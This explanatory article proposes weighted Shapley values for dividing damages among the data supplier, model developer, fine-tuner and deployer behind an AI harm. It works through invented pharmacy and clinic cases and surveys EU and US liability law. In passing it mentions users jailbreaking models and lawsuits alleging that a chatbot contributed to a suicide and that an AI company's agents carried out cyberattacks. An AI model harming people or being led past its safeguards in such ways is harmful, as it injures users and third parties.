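# Weighted Shapley shares for dividing liability among the companies behind an AI system's harm

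## What has to be divided when several companies contribute to an AI system's harm?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a sum of money, such as a profit, a cost or a bill for damages, among the people or firms that produced it together. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve jointly and how their members might share the result. A later version, the weighted Shapley value, lets some members carry more of the jointly produced part than others. Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet showed in 1987 that only this family of rules satisfies a certain short list of conditions. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) proposed it for tort law, the law of civil wrongs, in cases where several wrongdoers have injured one victim. Dividing one sum of damages among the parties liable for it is called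 apportionment. AI systems are likely to produce many such cases, because companies now tend to assemble them from one another's data, models and services.

### Four roles in one harm

A data supplier collects, licenses or labels the material a model learns from. A model developer designs, trains and tests the model, and chooses what the training process rewards. A fine-tuner trains the finished model further on a narrower set of examples to suit a use such as medicine or customer service. A deployer makes the system available to users, chooses the audience, writes the standing instructions, sets the safeguards, and may monitor what happens afterwards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes the same chain as companies A to D and concludes that each company's proportional contribution to a harm is hard to prove under existing doctrine.

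Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the safe dose of a drug, and the customer is injured. The data supplier had sold medical texts with misplaced decimal points. The developer trained the model on them without checking the dosages. The fine-tuner, wanting a more helpful assistant, trained the model to stop referring dosage questions to a pharmacist. The pharmacy, which was the deployer, had turned off the human review that would have caught the message. Each of the four companies could have prevented the injury or made it less likely.

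None of the four could see the whole chain, though. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while the deployers that customise a model for the setting where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. (They count any company that adapts a model for a particular use as a deployer, including fine-tuners.) Some risks also arise only when several companies' technologies interact, and stay hidden until somebody runs the combined system. This matters for apportionment because inspecting each company separately and adding up the results would miss such harms.

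One firm can hold several of the four roles. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and they stress that organisations frequently hold several roles. OpenAI, for instance, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. If one company made mistakes in both training and deploying the system, it is liable for both, so there is less to divide. The hard cases involve separate companies, with separate insurers, that each made a different mistake.

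### Whom the victim can sue, and who pays in the end

There are two separate legal questions: which companies the injured customer can collect from, and how the companies will divide the payment among themselves. A country can answer them in quite different ways.

Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole sum from any liable party. A party that has paid the victim can then claim the other liable parties' shares from them, which is called contribution, or usually recourse in European texts. Under several liability, each party owes the victim only its own share. Ferey and Dehez note that both regimes need a sharing rule. The rule is needed immediately under several liability, but only when the paying party seeks contribution under joint and several liability.

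Suppose a court sets the customer's damages at $100,000 and finds three companies liable, with shares of 50% for the developer, 30% for the fine-tuner and 20% for the deployer. The fine-tuner is bankrupt and can pay nothing. Under several liability, the customer collects $50,000 from the developer and $20,000 from the deployer, and loses the remaining $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from the deployer, who then recovers $50,000 from the developer but cannot recover the fine-tuner's $30,000. Some legal systems leave that loss with whoever paid, while others divide it among the solvent companies in proportion to their shares, here 5 to 2 between the developer and the deployer.

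| Rule | Customer receives | Developer pays | Fine-tuner pays | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $70,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several, payer bears the missing share | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several, solvent parties split the missing share | $100,000 | $71,429 | $0 | $28,571 |

The weighted Shapley value is a candidate for setting the 50, 30 and 20 percent shares, so it addresses how the companies settle among themselves. It affects what the victim can collect only under several liability, where she loses whatever share the rule assigns to a bankrupt company. Under joint and several liability, the choice of formula matters little to her as long as one of the companies can pay. Letting her collect everything from one party is usually justified as protection against a wrongdoer's insolvency, as Bruno Deffains explains for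 French law in a 2022 preface to Ferey and Dehez.

### The law in December 2026

Europe's main instrument is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An older directive from 1985 continues to apply to products that reached the market by that date.

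The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product (Article 4), and its explanatory recitals add that courts should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A developer whose model is built into another company's product can be liable as the maker of a defective component, alongside the maker of the product (Article 8). A fine-tuner also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service. It is not liable if it proves that the defect lies in a part that its changes did not affect (Article 11).

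The directive covers data suppliers and deployers only in some cases. Under the recitals, information is not a product, so a company that sold a fixed set of training texts is probably outside the directive. A company that supplies a continuous feed may be covered, because the recitals give live traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a service that counts as a component. A deployer that uses another company's system is not a manufacturer unless it put its own name on the product, had it made, or substantially modified it. Data suppliers and deployers can still face claims under national fault law, which the directive does not affect.

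The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. It compensates natural persons for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property that they do not use only for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Pure economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The overdosed customer is therefore covered, but a loan applicant rejected by a biased model would have to sue on some other basis.

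The directive has few rules on dividing damages. Where two or more companies are liable for the same damage, victims can hold them liable jointly and severally (Article 12). A company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to a third party's contribution (Article 13). A company that has paid can pursue the others "in accordance with national law" (Article 14). The only firm rule on recourse bars a claim rather than setting its size. Under that rule, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product cannot recover from that firm if it agreed by contract to waive the right. Free software supplied by its developers outside any commercial activity is exempt, so if it is defective, the company that built it into a product is liable to the victim and the developers are not. The companies that must divide the damages can therefore be fewer than the parties that helped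 cause the harm.

National law provides criteria for dividing liability but little guidance on calculating the shares. In Deffains's account of the French rules, wrongdoers contribute in proportion to the gravity and causal role of their conduct. If none of the parties was at fault, their shares depend on causal role alone, and if that can't settle the shares, they pay equally. A French judge in the pharmacy case would have to weigh gravity and causal role without any instruction on how much each should count.

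A second European text, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with fault. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Its main purpose was to help victims obtain evidence and prove causation, so it would not have supplied a formula for shares either. The withdrawal is still contested, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for a new liability act, while the centre-right answered that the EU's AI Act was enough. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). For now, companies face separate fault rules in 27 member states. A report that Mozilla commissioned from the law professor Beatriz Botero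 Arcila treats the sharing of liability along the chain as a separate step of the analysis. It recommends shared, fault-based liability as the baseline, which settles who should be in the group but not what percentage each should pay.

American tort law is mostly state law, and the states differ on who should bear an insolvent party's share. Maryland and Massachusetts keep joint and several liability. Arizona has replaced it with several liability in most cases. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole only if the jury assigns it more than half of the responsibility. In California, defendants are generally jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The basis for contribution varies too. Massachusetts divides liability equally among the parties, whatever their relative fault.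 Most states ask a jury for percentages, and the jury need not show how it reached them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, recommends dividing by causation before dividing by responsibility.

Few American laws deal with these roles directly. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence of other parties' fault, and the law does not change how liability is divided among the parties.

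Courts have been deciding who can be a defendant. Hilbert recounts that in the suit over a teenager's suicide against Character Technologies, which makes a companion chatbot, Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites a federal court in California that let a claim proceed against Workday, a vendor of job-screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. It also cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by the company's agents, a case that will test how much protection a developer must build in. These disputes push liability both up and down the supply chain, which makes it more likely that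 several solvent companies will one day owe the same damages.

Congress is considering several AI liability proposals but has enacted none. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. In September, Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a Senate draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws. The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability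 Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays.

Laws on both sides of the Atlantic contain many rules about who is liable but very few about how much each party should pay. The formulas that do exist, such as equal division by head, don't account for what each company did. Scholars have mostly offered criteria. Hilbert would make each party's share proportional to how far its intent shaped the harmful output. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation rather than damages, would consider contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity. These factors are sensible, but a judge who accepted all of them would still not know whether the fine-tuner owes 20% or 40%.

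### From causes to shares

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which a fault is a cause of the damage if the damage would not have occurred without it. If all four faults in the pharmacy case pass this test, each is a cause of the whole injury. Because the test gives only a yes or no for each fault, it can't determine what percentage of the liability to assign to each.

A rule that looks only at what would have happened without each fault can also clear everybody. Harm is overdetermined when it would have occurred even without one or more of the faults that contributed to it. If two data suppliers had each sold texts bad enough to produce the wrong dose, each could truthfully argue that its own error made no difference. The rule also works poorly when there is a pre-empted cause, a fault that would have caused the damage had another fault not caused it first. Suppose a botched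 software update due at noon would have produced the same wrong dose, but an older error had already led the customer to take the pills that morning. The update would then have caused nothing.

The Shapley value uses the same kind of counterfactual, but for groups of companies, and measures how much damage would have occurred if only the companies in each group had been at fault. With two companies, this takes only three figures. In a simplified version of the pharmacy case, without the data supplier and the fine-tuner, only the developer and the deployer are at fault. If the deployer had acted properly and kept its human review, the developer's error would still have slipped through sometimes and caused a milder injury, with damage of $40,000. If the developer had acted properly, the missing review would have caused $0 in damage, because there would have been no wrong dose to catch. With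 both at fault, the damage is $100,000.

Now let the two faults arrive one after the other, and charge each company for the damage that its arrival adds. That added damage is its marginal contribution. If the developer comes first, it adds $40,000 and the deployer adds the remaining $60,000. If the deployer comes first, it adds nothing and the developer adds the full $100,000. The orders are a device of calculation and need not match what happened. Since there is no reason to prefer either, the Shapley value takes the average:

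- Developer: (40,000 + 100,000) / 2 = $70,000
- Deployer: (60,000 + 0) / 2 = $30,000

In general, write v(A) and v(B) for the damage that A or B would have caused alone, and v(AB) for the damage that they caused together. A's share is then

½ × [v(A) + v(AB) − v(B)],

and B's share is the same expression with the letters exchanged. The two always add up to v(AB), so the companies pay exactly the damages and no more.

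The same shares can be found without considering orders of arrival. The developer pays the $40,000 that it would have caused alone, and the two companies split equally the other $60,000, which arises only when both are at fault. Ferey and Dehez divide liability the same way when one wrongdoer causes an injury and a second makes it worse. The first pays for the initial damage and half of the aggravation, and the second pays the other half. Ferey and Dehez object to charging each only for the damage it immediately caused, because without the first wrongdoer there would have been nothing to aggravate. If neither fault could have done any damage without the other, the two companies split the whole sum equally.

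A court might hesitate to split the shared harm equally if, for example, the pharmacy switched off its review to save money, after a warning, while the developer made an honest mistake. Ferey and Dehez would let a judge depart from equality by assigning weights that reflect misconduct or negligence. If the pharmacy's weight is twice the developer's, the pharmacy pays $40,000 of the shared $60,000 and the developer pays $20,000, which brings the developer's total bill to $60,000. Because the weights affect only the shared part, they cannot bring the developer's bill below the $40,000 of harm it would have caused alone, whatever the judge thinks of the pharmacy's conduct.

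## How is a harm turned into a game whose players are the companies?

With two companies, three damage figures were enough to compute the shares. Four companies can form fifteen groups, and the Shapley calculation requires a damage figure for each. All but one of these figures are for situations that never happened, so the court has to specify exactly what it assumes when it leaves a company out.

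### Four faults at a clinic

In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI assistant to advise patients about their medicines. The assistant gives a patient bad advice, the patient is injured, and the court sets damages at $120,000. The clinic, as deployer (P), had omitted the human review that should have checked the advice. The developer (M) had left a known defect in the model, which gave firm advice on conflicting information instead of flagging the conflict. The data supplier (D) had delivered records contaminated with wrong doses, and the fine-tuner (F) had failed to filter them out before training the model on them.

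The harm game consists of the set of actors, N = {D, M, F, P}, and a function v. For any group S of actors, v(S) is the damage that would have occurred if the members of S had acted as they did and everyone else had acted properly. The values below are in thousands of dollars.

| Companies at fault | v(S) | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Any group without P | 0 | A reviewer would have caught the bad advice. |
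| P without M, whatever D and F did | 12 | The model would have made a small error of the kind that careful developers can't fully prevent. It would have flagged any conflict that the contaminated records created. |
| P and M, but not both D and F | 60 | The defect would have led to a worse error, but no contaminated records would have reached the model. |
| All four | 120 | The model would have presented a wrong dose from the records as firm advice. |

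The third row covers three groups. If the supplier had delivered clean records, the missing filter would have let nothing bad through. If the fine-tuner had filtered the records, the contamination would have stopped there. So either company could have prevented the last 60 by itself. If nobody had been at fault, the damage would have been zero. In a real case, some injury might have happened anyway, and the court would have to subtract it before dividing the rest.

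### Coalitions that nobody formed

Game theorists call any group of players a coalition, which is misleading here because the companies in it need not have agreed to act together. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call v(S) the group's "potential damage", and they state in a later article that every coalition except the full one is hypothetical. The data supplier and the clinic form the coalition {D, P} even if neither has heard of the other. Cen and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that companies can see little of the AI supply chain beyond their own contractual partners, so such companies will often be strangers to each other.

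The players don't have to be capable of agreeing with one another. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the error in a forecast of loan losses among three component models, which predict defaults, the loss on each default and early repayments. A component "plays" when its estimate replaces the true figure. When only the default model plays, for example, the calculation combines its estimate with the true figures for the other two. In the harm game, a company likewise plays when its faulty conduct replaces proper conduct.

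Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, take coordination into account. They imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish and does so too. None of them could have changed much alone, so each one's individual blame is near zero. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore base a group's blame on how much it could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, and they lower that blame according to how difficult the coordination would have been. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members.

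This account is reasonable for moral blame but would be awkward for damages. If the fishermen shared no language, coordination would be nearly impossible and the group's blame would be close to zero. A court that has found four companies liable for $120,000 has to divide that full amount, however hard it would have been for the companies to talk to each other. The harm game also requires no coordination, since each company only had to do its own job properly.

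### Splitting the damage into dividends

The fifteen values become easier to use once they are broken into dividends. A coalition's dividend is the part of the damage that appears only when all its members are at fault together. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1959, and Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, gives the procedure: start with the smallest coalitions, and from each coalition's value subtract the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In symbols, writing Δ(S) for the dividend of S,

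Δ(S) = v(S) − the sum of Δ(T) over all non-empty groups T inside S, other than S itself.

For single companies there is nothing to subtract, so Δ(P) = 12 and the other three have dividends of zero. For the developer and the clinic together,

Δ(M, P) = v(M, P) − Δ(M) − Δ(P) = 60 − 0 − 12 = 48.

Most of the other coalitions drop out because of a lemma that Dehez takes from earlier work. Call one player necessary for another if the second adds nothing to any coalition that lacks the first. Then every coalition that contains the second player without the first has a dividend of zero. In the clinic case, P is necessary for everyone, since review would have stopped all the harm. M is necessary for D and F, and D and F are necessary for each other. A coalition that includes D or F can therefore have a dividend only if it includes all four companies, and one that includes M must also include P. That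 leaves only the full group to work out:

Δ(D, M, F, P) = v(N) − Δ(P) − Δ(M, P) = 120 − 12 − 48 = 60.

The three dividends add up to the damages of 120, and each has a plain meaning:

- The 12 is the harm that the clinic's missing review would have caused even if the other three companies had been careful.
- The 48 is the extra harm from the model's defect when nobody was checking its advice.
- The 60 is the further harm from the contaminated records, which needed the supplier's error, the missing filter, the defect and the missing review.

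Weights affect only the shared parts, as in the pharmacy case, so the clinic pays the 12 alone. A dividend is negative when two faults together do less damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

### What a company outside the group is assumed to have done

Every figure in the case depends on what the court substitutes for the actual conduct of the companies outside S. It could assume that they were absent, that they took reasonable care, or that their products performed to specification. The court chooses this baseline before it chooses any weights, and the baseline can shift more money between the companies than the weights can.

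Ferey and Dehez use two of these baselines without distinguishing them. They explain their rule by asking what would have happened if the first wrongdoer "had not been there", but elsewhere they describe a coalition as the world that would have existed if someone had not acted wrongfully. The choice of baseline makes little difference for a careless driver who hits a pedestrian, because the pedestrian is unhurt whether the driver stays at home or drives carefully. It matters much more for the developer of a base model, a general model that other companies adapt for their own products.

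Suppose the developer, the data supplier and the fine-tuner in the clinic case all took reasonable care, but the clinic still omitted its review and the damage was 12. If the baseline is reasonable care, v(P) = 12 and v(M, P) = 12. The developer adds nothing to the damage, so the clinic pays for all of it. If the baseline is instead absence, then without the developer there would have been no model and therefore no assistant, so v(P) = 0, while v(M, P) is still 12. Under an equal split, the developer then pays 6, although it did nothing wrong.

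The developer would face the same charge in every dispute over every product built on its model. With absence as the baseline, the developer counts as necessary for all the companies downstream, so by Dehez's lemma every dividend that involves one of them must also include the developer. Even if the developer did leave the defect in, absence overstates its fault. Leaving the supplier and the fine-tuner aside, the clinic's own 12 would move into the part it shares with the developer, which would grow from 48 to 60. A court using absence would also have to ask whether the clinic would have bought a similar model from another company, which has nothing to do with the defect.

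Negligence law already uses reasonable care as its point of comparison. In the careful but-for inquiry that Robertson (2009) sets out, the court imagines the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to make it non-negligent and changes nothing else. Product liability makes a similar comparison. Ferey and Dehez take an example from the *Restatement* in which a driver carelessly hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the passenger door open, and the passenger is thrown out. The jury has to estimate the injuries that the passenger would have suffered if the door had stayed shut. It does not consider what would have happened if the car had no doors or the manufacturer had never existed.

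The same distinction appears in competition law. Napel and Welter, in *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages*, measure a firm's responsibility for a cartel's overcharges by how much lower the damages would have been if the firm had refused to collaborate. A firm that refuses to join still sells and competes in the market, so its refusal affects prices differently than its disappearance would.

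A baseline in which the party is absent suits some forms of strict liability, where the law makes someone pay for harm from an activity however careful they were. If the keeper of a wild animal is liable for keeping it at all, for example, the relevant comparison is a world in which nobody kept it. The baseline should therefore depend on the reason each party is liable, and one game can combine several baselines. A developer strictly liable for a defective model would be compared with a developer whose model lacked the defect, and a clinic liable for negligence would be compared with a careful clinic.

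Performance to specification is the most precise of the three baselines. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi treat each component of a machine as a function from inputs to an output, and "fix" a faulty component by replacing it with one that meets its specification. They prove that a component meeting its specification can't be part of a cause of the failure, so its supplier pays nothing.

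Someone still has to decide how far to correct the fault. In one example from Aryan and colleagues, a car is travelling at 14 metres per second but its speedometer shows 19, when the specification allows an error of 1. The radar and the braking controller are also inaccurate. The car brakes with a force of 326, and 250 or more counts as a failure. Aryan and colleagues correct the speedometer only as far as the specification requires, to 15. The force drops to 262, so correcting this one component doesn't prevent the failure. Correcting it to the true speed of 14 would have reduced the force to 246, and the speedometer would have counted as a cause by itself.

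Reasonable care is also open to interpretation. Suppose that the developer in the clinic case only had to warn the clinic about the defect, not repair it, and that a warning would have prevented half of the extra 48. If we again leave out the supplier and the fine-tuner, v(P) would rise from 12 to 36, and the part that the clinic shares with the developer would fall to 24. If the defect was so dangerous that a careful developer would not have released the model at all, reasonable care and absence would give the same result.

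Specifications are useful between a car maker and its parts suppliers, who can write them into their contracts, but less useful for a language model, whose developer can rarely specify the right answer to every question. A company can also meet a bad specification, and Aryan and colleagues leave design flaws to future work. Courts have long refused to treat industry practice as decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

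What counts as reasonable care for AI developers is still being worked out. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points to emerging industry standards for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat a developer's safeguards, training constraints and provisions for human oversight as evidence of whether it took enough care. A judge could use these standards and evidence to decide what the developer should have done, and would then have to estimate how much damage would have occurred even if the developer had done it.

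### Who counts as a player

Liability law largely settles which companies are in the set N of players. Blycha and colleagues propose registering who holds each layer of an AI system, so that whoever controls a layer can be held liable for its failure. The register would help a court list the players, but it wouldn't determine how to divide the last 60 in the clinic case, which came from the combined faults of four companies.

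Leaving out a company that contributed to the harm changes what the others pay. Suppose the developer was exempt from liability because it had given its model away outside any commercial activity. If the court removes the developer from N but keeps its defect as a background fact, the clinic's fault alone accounts for 60, and the clinic has to pay all of the 48 that it would otherwise have shared. The court could instead keep the developer in the calculation and then decide who bears its unpaid share, as it would for a bankrupt company. This at least shows how much of the bill comes from the exemption.

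Users can be players too. Hilbert treats them as a separate layer of the chain, with their own duties to heed warnings and avoid misuse. The difficult case is a user who jailbreaks a model, or tricks it into ignoring its safeguards. Developers may argue that this breaks the chain of causation, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would accept this defence only for sophisticated attempts. The harm game gives much the same result if the baseline is reasonable care. If an attack would have beaten even good safeguards, the harm would have happened without the developer's carelessness, so the developer's marginal contribution is zero. But if good safeguards would have stopped the attack, the harm required both the user's misuse and the developer's carelessness, so the two share liability.

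The victim may also have been at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning. Ferey and Dehez allow for this by making the victim a player and deducting her share from her compensation. If the patient's share of the 120 were 20, the companies would owe her 100. Absence fails most plainly as a general baseline when the victim is a player. No injury can happen without somebody to injure, so every victim would count as necessary to her own harm, and using absence as the baseline would reduce her compensation merely because she was there.

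The number of players depends on how data suppliers are counted. A model may learn from one company's records or from those of thousands of contributors, and researchers have applied the Shapley value at both scales. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) distinguishes methods that value single training examples from its own, which values whole data providers. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) points out that anyone who values contributions along an AI pipeline must first specify the units and what each combination of them is worth. For damages, the natural unit is a person or company, because only they can owe money.

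The number of suppliers is still open, and it greatly affects the shares under equal division. In the clinic case, a single supplier would bear a quarter of the last 60. If 97 suppliers had each delivered a batch, and the harm needed all 97 batches, 100 companies would divide that 60, and the suppliers would together bear 97% of it. The fine-tuner's part would fall from 15 to 0.6, although its conduct was the same. Weights can correct this. If each of the 97 suppliers has a weight of 1/97 and each other company has a weight of 1, the suppliers together bear a quarter again.

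Mergers cause the reverse problem. If the developer and the fine-tuner in the clinic case were one company, an equal split would divide the last 60 three ways instead of four, and the clinic and the data supplier would each pay 20 of it instead of 15. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, 2025) compares health-care AI supply chains under several market structures, including one in which a single company runs successive stages.

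## How does the Kalai-Samet rule compute each company's share?

The weighted Shapley value divides each dividend among the companies that share it in proportion to their weights rather than equally. A company's weight is a positive number set outside the harm game, for example according to the company's control over the risk.

Shapley introduced the weights in his 1953 doctoral thesis at Princeton. Owen (1968), in *A Note on the Shapley Value*, suggested that they measure how slowly each player reaches a decision. Kalai and Samet (1987) gave the general version of the rule in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, with business and bargaining in mind rather than torts. In their opening example, two players can earn a profit only by working together. An equal split looks wrong if the project needs more effort from one of them, or if one represents many people and the other only a few.

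Kalai and Samet added weight systems, which let some players have zero weight relative to others. They also gave five conditions that only the resulting rules satisfy. They described a second family of rules, the dual weighted values, which use the weights to divide a harm that any one of several faults would have been enough to cause.

### Dividing one dividend at a time

The rule starts from the simplest harm, one that occurs only if every company in some group S is at fault. If the damage is $1, game theorists call this the unanimity game of S and write it u(S). Companies outside S pay nothing. Those inside S pay in proportion to their weights, so company i pays w(i) / w(S), where w(S) is the group's total weight.

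Every harm game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by the group's dividend. For the clinic case, in thousands of dollars,

v = 12 × u(P) + 48 × u(M, P) + 60 × u(D, M, F, P).

For example, the group of the data supplier, the developer and the clinic contains P and the pair M and P, but not all four companies, so its sum is 12 + 48 = 60, which matches the original table.

The rule is linear, which means that a company's share of the whole sum is the total of its shares of the pieces. Company i therefore pays

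the sum, over all groups S that contain i, of Δ(S) × w(i) / w(S).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary Shapley value. The clinic pays the 12 alone, the developer and the clinic pay 24 each of the 48, and all four pay 15 each of the 60:

- Data supplier: 15
- Developer: 24 + 15 = 39
- Fine-tuner: 15
- Clinic: 12 + 24 + 15 = 51

Suppose, for illustration, that the court gives the supplier a weight of 1, the developer 2, the fine-tuner 3 and the clinic 4. Only the developer's and the clinic's weights count for the 48, so the developer pays 2/6 of it and the clinic 4/6. All four weights count for the 60, and they add up to 10.

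| Part of the damage | Supplier (1) | Developer (2) | Fine-tuner (3) | Clinic (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, clinic alone | – | – | – | 12 |
| 48, developer and clinic | – | 48 × 2/6 = 16 | – | 48 × 4/6 = 32 |
| 60, all four | 60 × 1/10 = 6 | 60 × 2/10 = 12 | 60 × 3/10 = 18 | 60 × 4/10 = 24 |
| Total of 120 | 6 | 28 | 18 | 68 |

The clinic has 40% of the total weight but pays about 57% of the damages, because it is involved in every part of the harm. The developer has a smaller weight than the fine-tuner but pays more, because the fine-tuner's fault mattered only for the last 60. A company's weight is therefore not its percentage of the damages, and a judge who wanted the clinic to pay 40% of the 120 could not do so by giving it 40% of the weight.

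Only the ratios between the weights matter. Weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 give the same result as weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, as Shan and Chu (2026) note in *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks*. They use the rule to divide highway tolls among stretches of road, and one of their examples has three players. Players 1 and 2 jointly produce 60, and players 2 and 3 jointly produce 30. With equal weights, the three receive 30, 45 and 15. If player 2 has twice the weight of each other player, they receive 20, 60 and 10. Player 2 gains 10 from player 1 and 5 from player 3, and nothing moves between players 1 and 3 because they produce nothing together.

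The court can start with a larger group instead of working upwards from the smallest. Kalai and Samet show that this more flexible procedure, which the game theorist Michael Maschler proposed for the ordinary Shapley value, also works with weights. Suppose the court first divides the whole 120 by weight, so that the four companies provisionally pay 12, 24, 36 and 48. It then finds that the clinic's fault alone would have caused 12, and that the clinic and the developer together would have caused 60. It charges the clinic 12 and divides the other 48 between the clinic and the developer by weight. The companies have now paid 60 too much, so the court refunds the 60 to all four by weight. The supplier ends up with 12 − 6 = 6, the developer with 24 + 16 − 12 = 28, the fine-tuner with 36 − 18 = 18, and the clinic with 48 + 12 + 32 − 24 = 68, as before. A provisional division therefore need not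 affect the final one, as long as the court keeps the same weights.

### The same shares from random orders

The averaging over orders of arrival that gave the two-company shares can also be weighted, so that some orders are more likely than others. Kalai and Samet build each order from the end, first picking the company that arrives last, with probability proportional to its weight. They then pick the next-to-last from the remaining companies in the same way, and continue until the order is complete.

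The supplier, developer, fine-tuner and clinic have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the clinic comes last with probability 4/10. If it does, the remaining weights add up to 6, and the developer comes third with probability 2/6. The fine-tuner then comes second with probability 3/4, which leaves the supplier first. The order supplier, fine-tuner, developer, clinic thus has a probability of 4/10 × 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/10. In this order, the first three companies add nothing, since the clinic's reviewer would still have caught the bad advice, and the clinic adds the full 120. The reverse order has a probability of 1/90, and in it the clinic adds 12, the developer 48, the fine-tuner nothing and the supplier 60.

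It isn't necessary to list all 24 orders. The clinic always adds at least 12. It adds another 48 whenever the developer has already arrived, and a further 60 if it comes last. Its expected bill is therefore

12 + 48 × (probability that P comes after M) + 60 × (probability that P comes last).

The last probability is 4/10. The other should be 4/6 if the two methods agree, and Dehez gives a procedure for whole-number weights that shows why. A bag holds ten balls, one for the supplier, two for the developer, three for the fine-tuner and four for the clinic, and they are all drawn at random, one at a time. A company takes its place in the order when its last ball comes out. The supplier's and the fine-tuner's balls don't affect whether the developer or the clinic comes later. Four of the remaining six balls are the clinic's, so the last of those six to be drawn is the clinic's with probability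 4/6. The clinic's expected bill is then 12 + 32 + 24 = 68.

When the weights aren't whole numbers, the same orders come from a formula that Owen found and Kalai and Samet extended. Each company arrives at a random moment between time 0 and time 1, and the probability that it has arrived by time t is t raised to the power of its weight. At time 1/2, the supplier, with weight 1, has arrived with probability 1/2, while the clinic, with weight 4, has arrived with probability only 1/16. Companies with larger weights therefore tend to arrive later, which fits Owen's interpretation of the weights as slowness.

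Skoda and Venel (2023), in *Weighted average-convexity and Shapley values*, describe the process in a direction that suits a court better. All the players start in one room and leave one by one, and each receives the difference its departure makes. In the clinic case, the calculation starts with what actually happened and corrects one fault at a time. Each company's turn is decided by a random draw among those remaining, with probability proportional to weight, and the company drawn pays for the damage its correction removes. A heavily weighted company tends to go early, while the other faults are still in place and correcting its own prevents the most harm.

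Arriving late raises a company's bill in the clinic case because the faults reinforce one another. In other games, arriving late can lower a player's share. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar random orders to value training data, where a copied example adds little once the original is there. A heavier weight makes an example arrive later, which can reduce the credit for duplicates. A heavier weight can also reduce a company's share of liability for harm if some dividends are negative. Dehez reports that Owen was the first to notice that raising a player's weight can lower its share. All the dividends in the clinic case are positive, so a heavier weight never reduces a company's bill in that case.

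### Companies in different classes

A court may want a company to pay nothing towards shared harm. If there is only one such company, the court can set its weight to zero. If there are two or more, the formula is undefined for any dividend that only those companies share, because it divides zero by zero. Replacing the zeros with very small weights doesn't determine how to split that dividend, because the split depends on the ratio between those weights.

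Kalai and Samet solve this by sorting the players into ranked classes and giving each player a positive weight within their class. The ranking and the weights together are called a weight system. Only the members of the highest class represented in a group pay that group's dividend, and they split it in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the court puts the data supplier in a lower class than the other three companies and keeps the same weights. The 12 and the 48 don't involve the supplier, so they are divided as before. The developer, the fine-tuner and the clinic now divide the 60 in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, paying 13.3, 20 and 26.7 of it.

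| Weights | Supplier | Developer | Fine-tuner | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15 | 39 | 15 | 51 |
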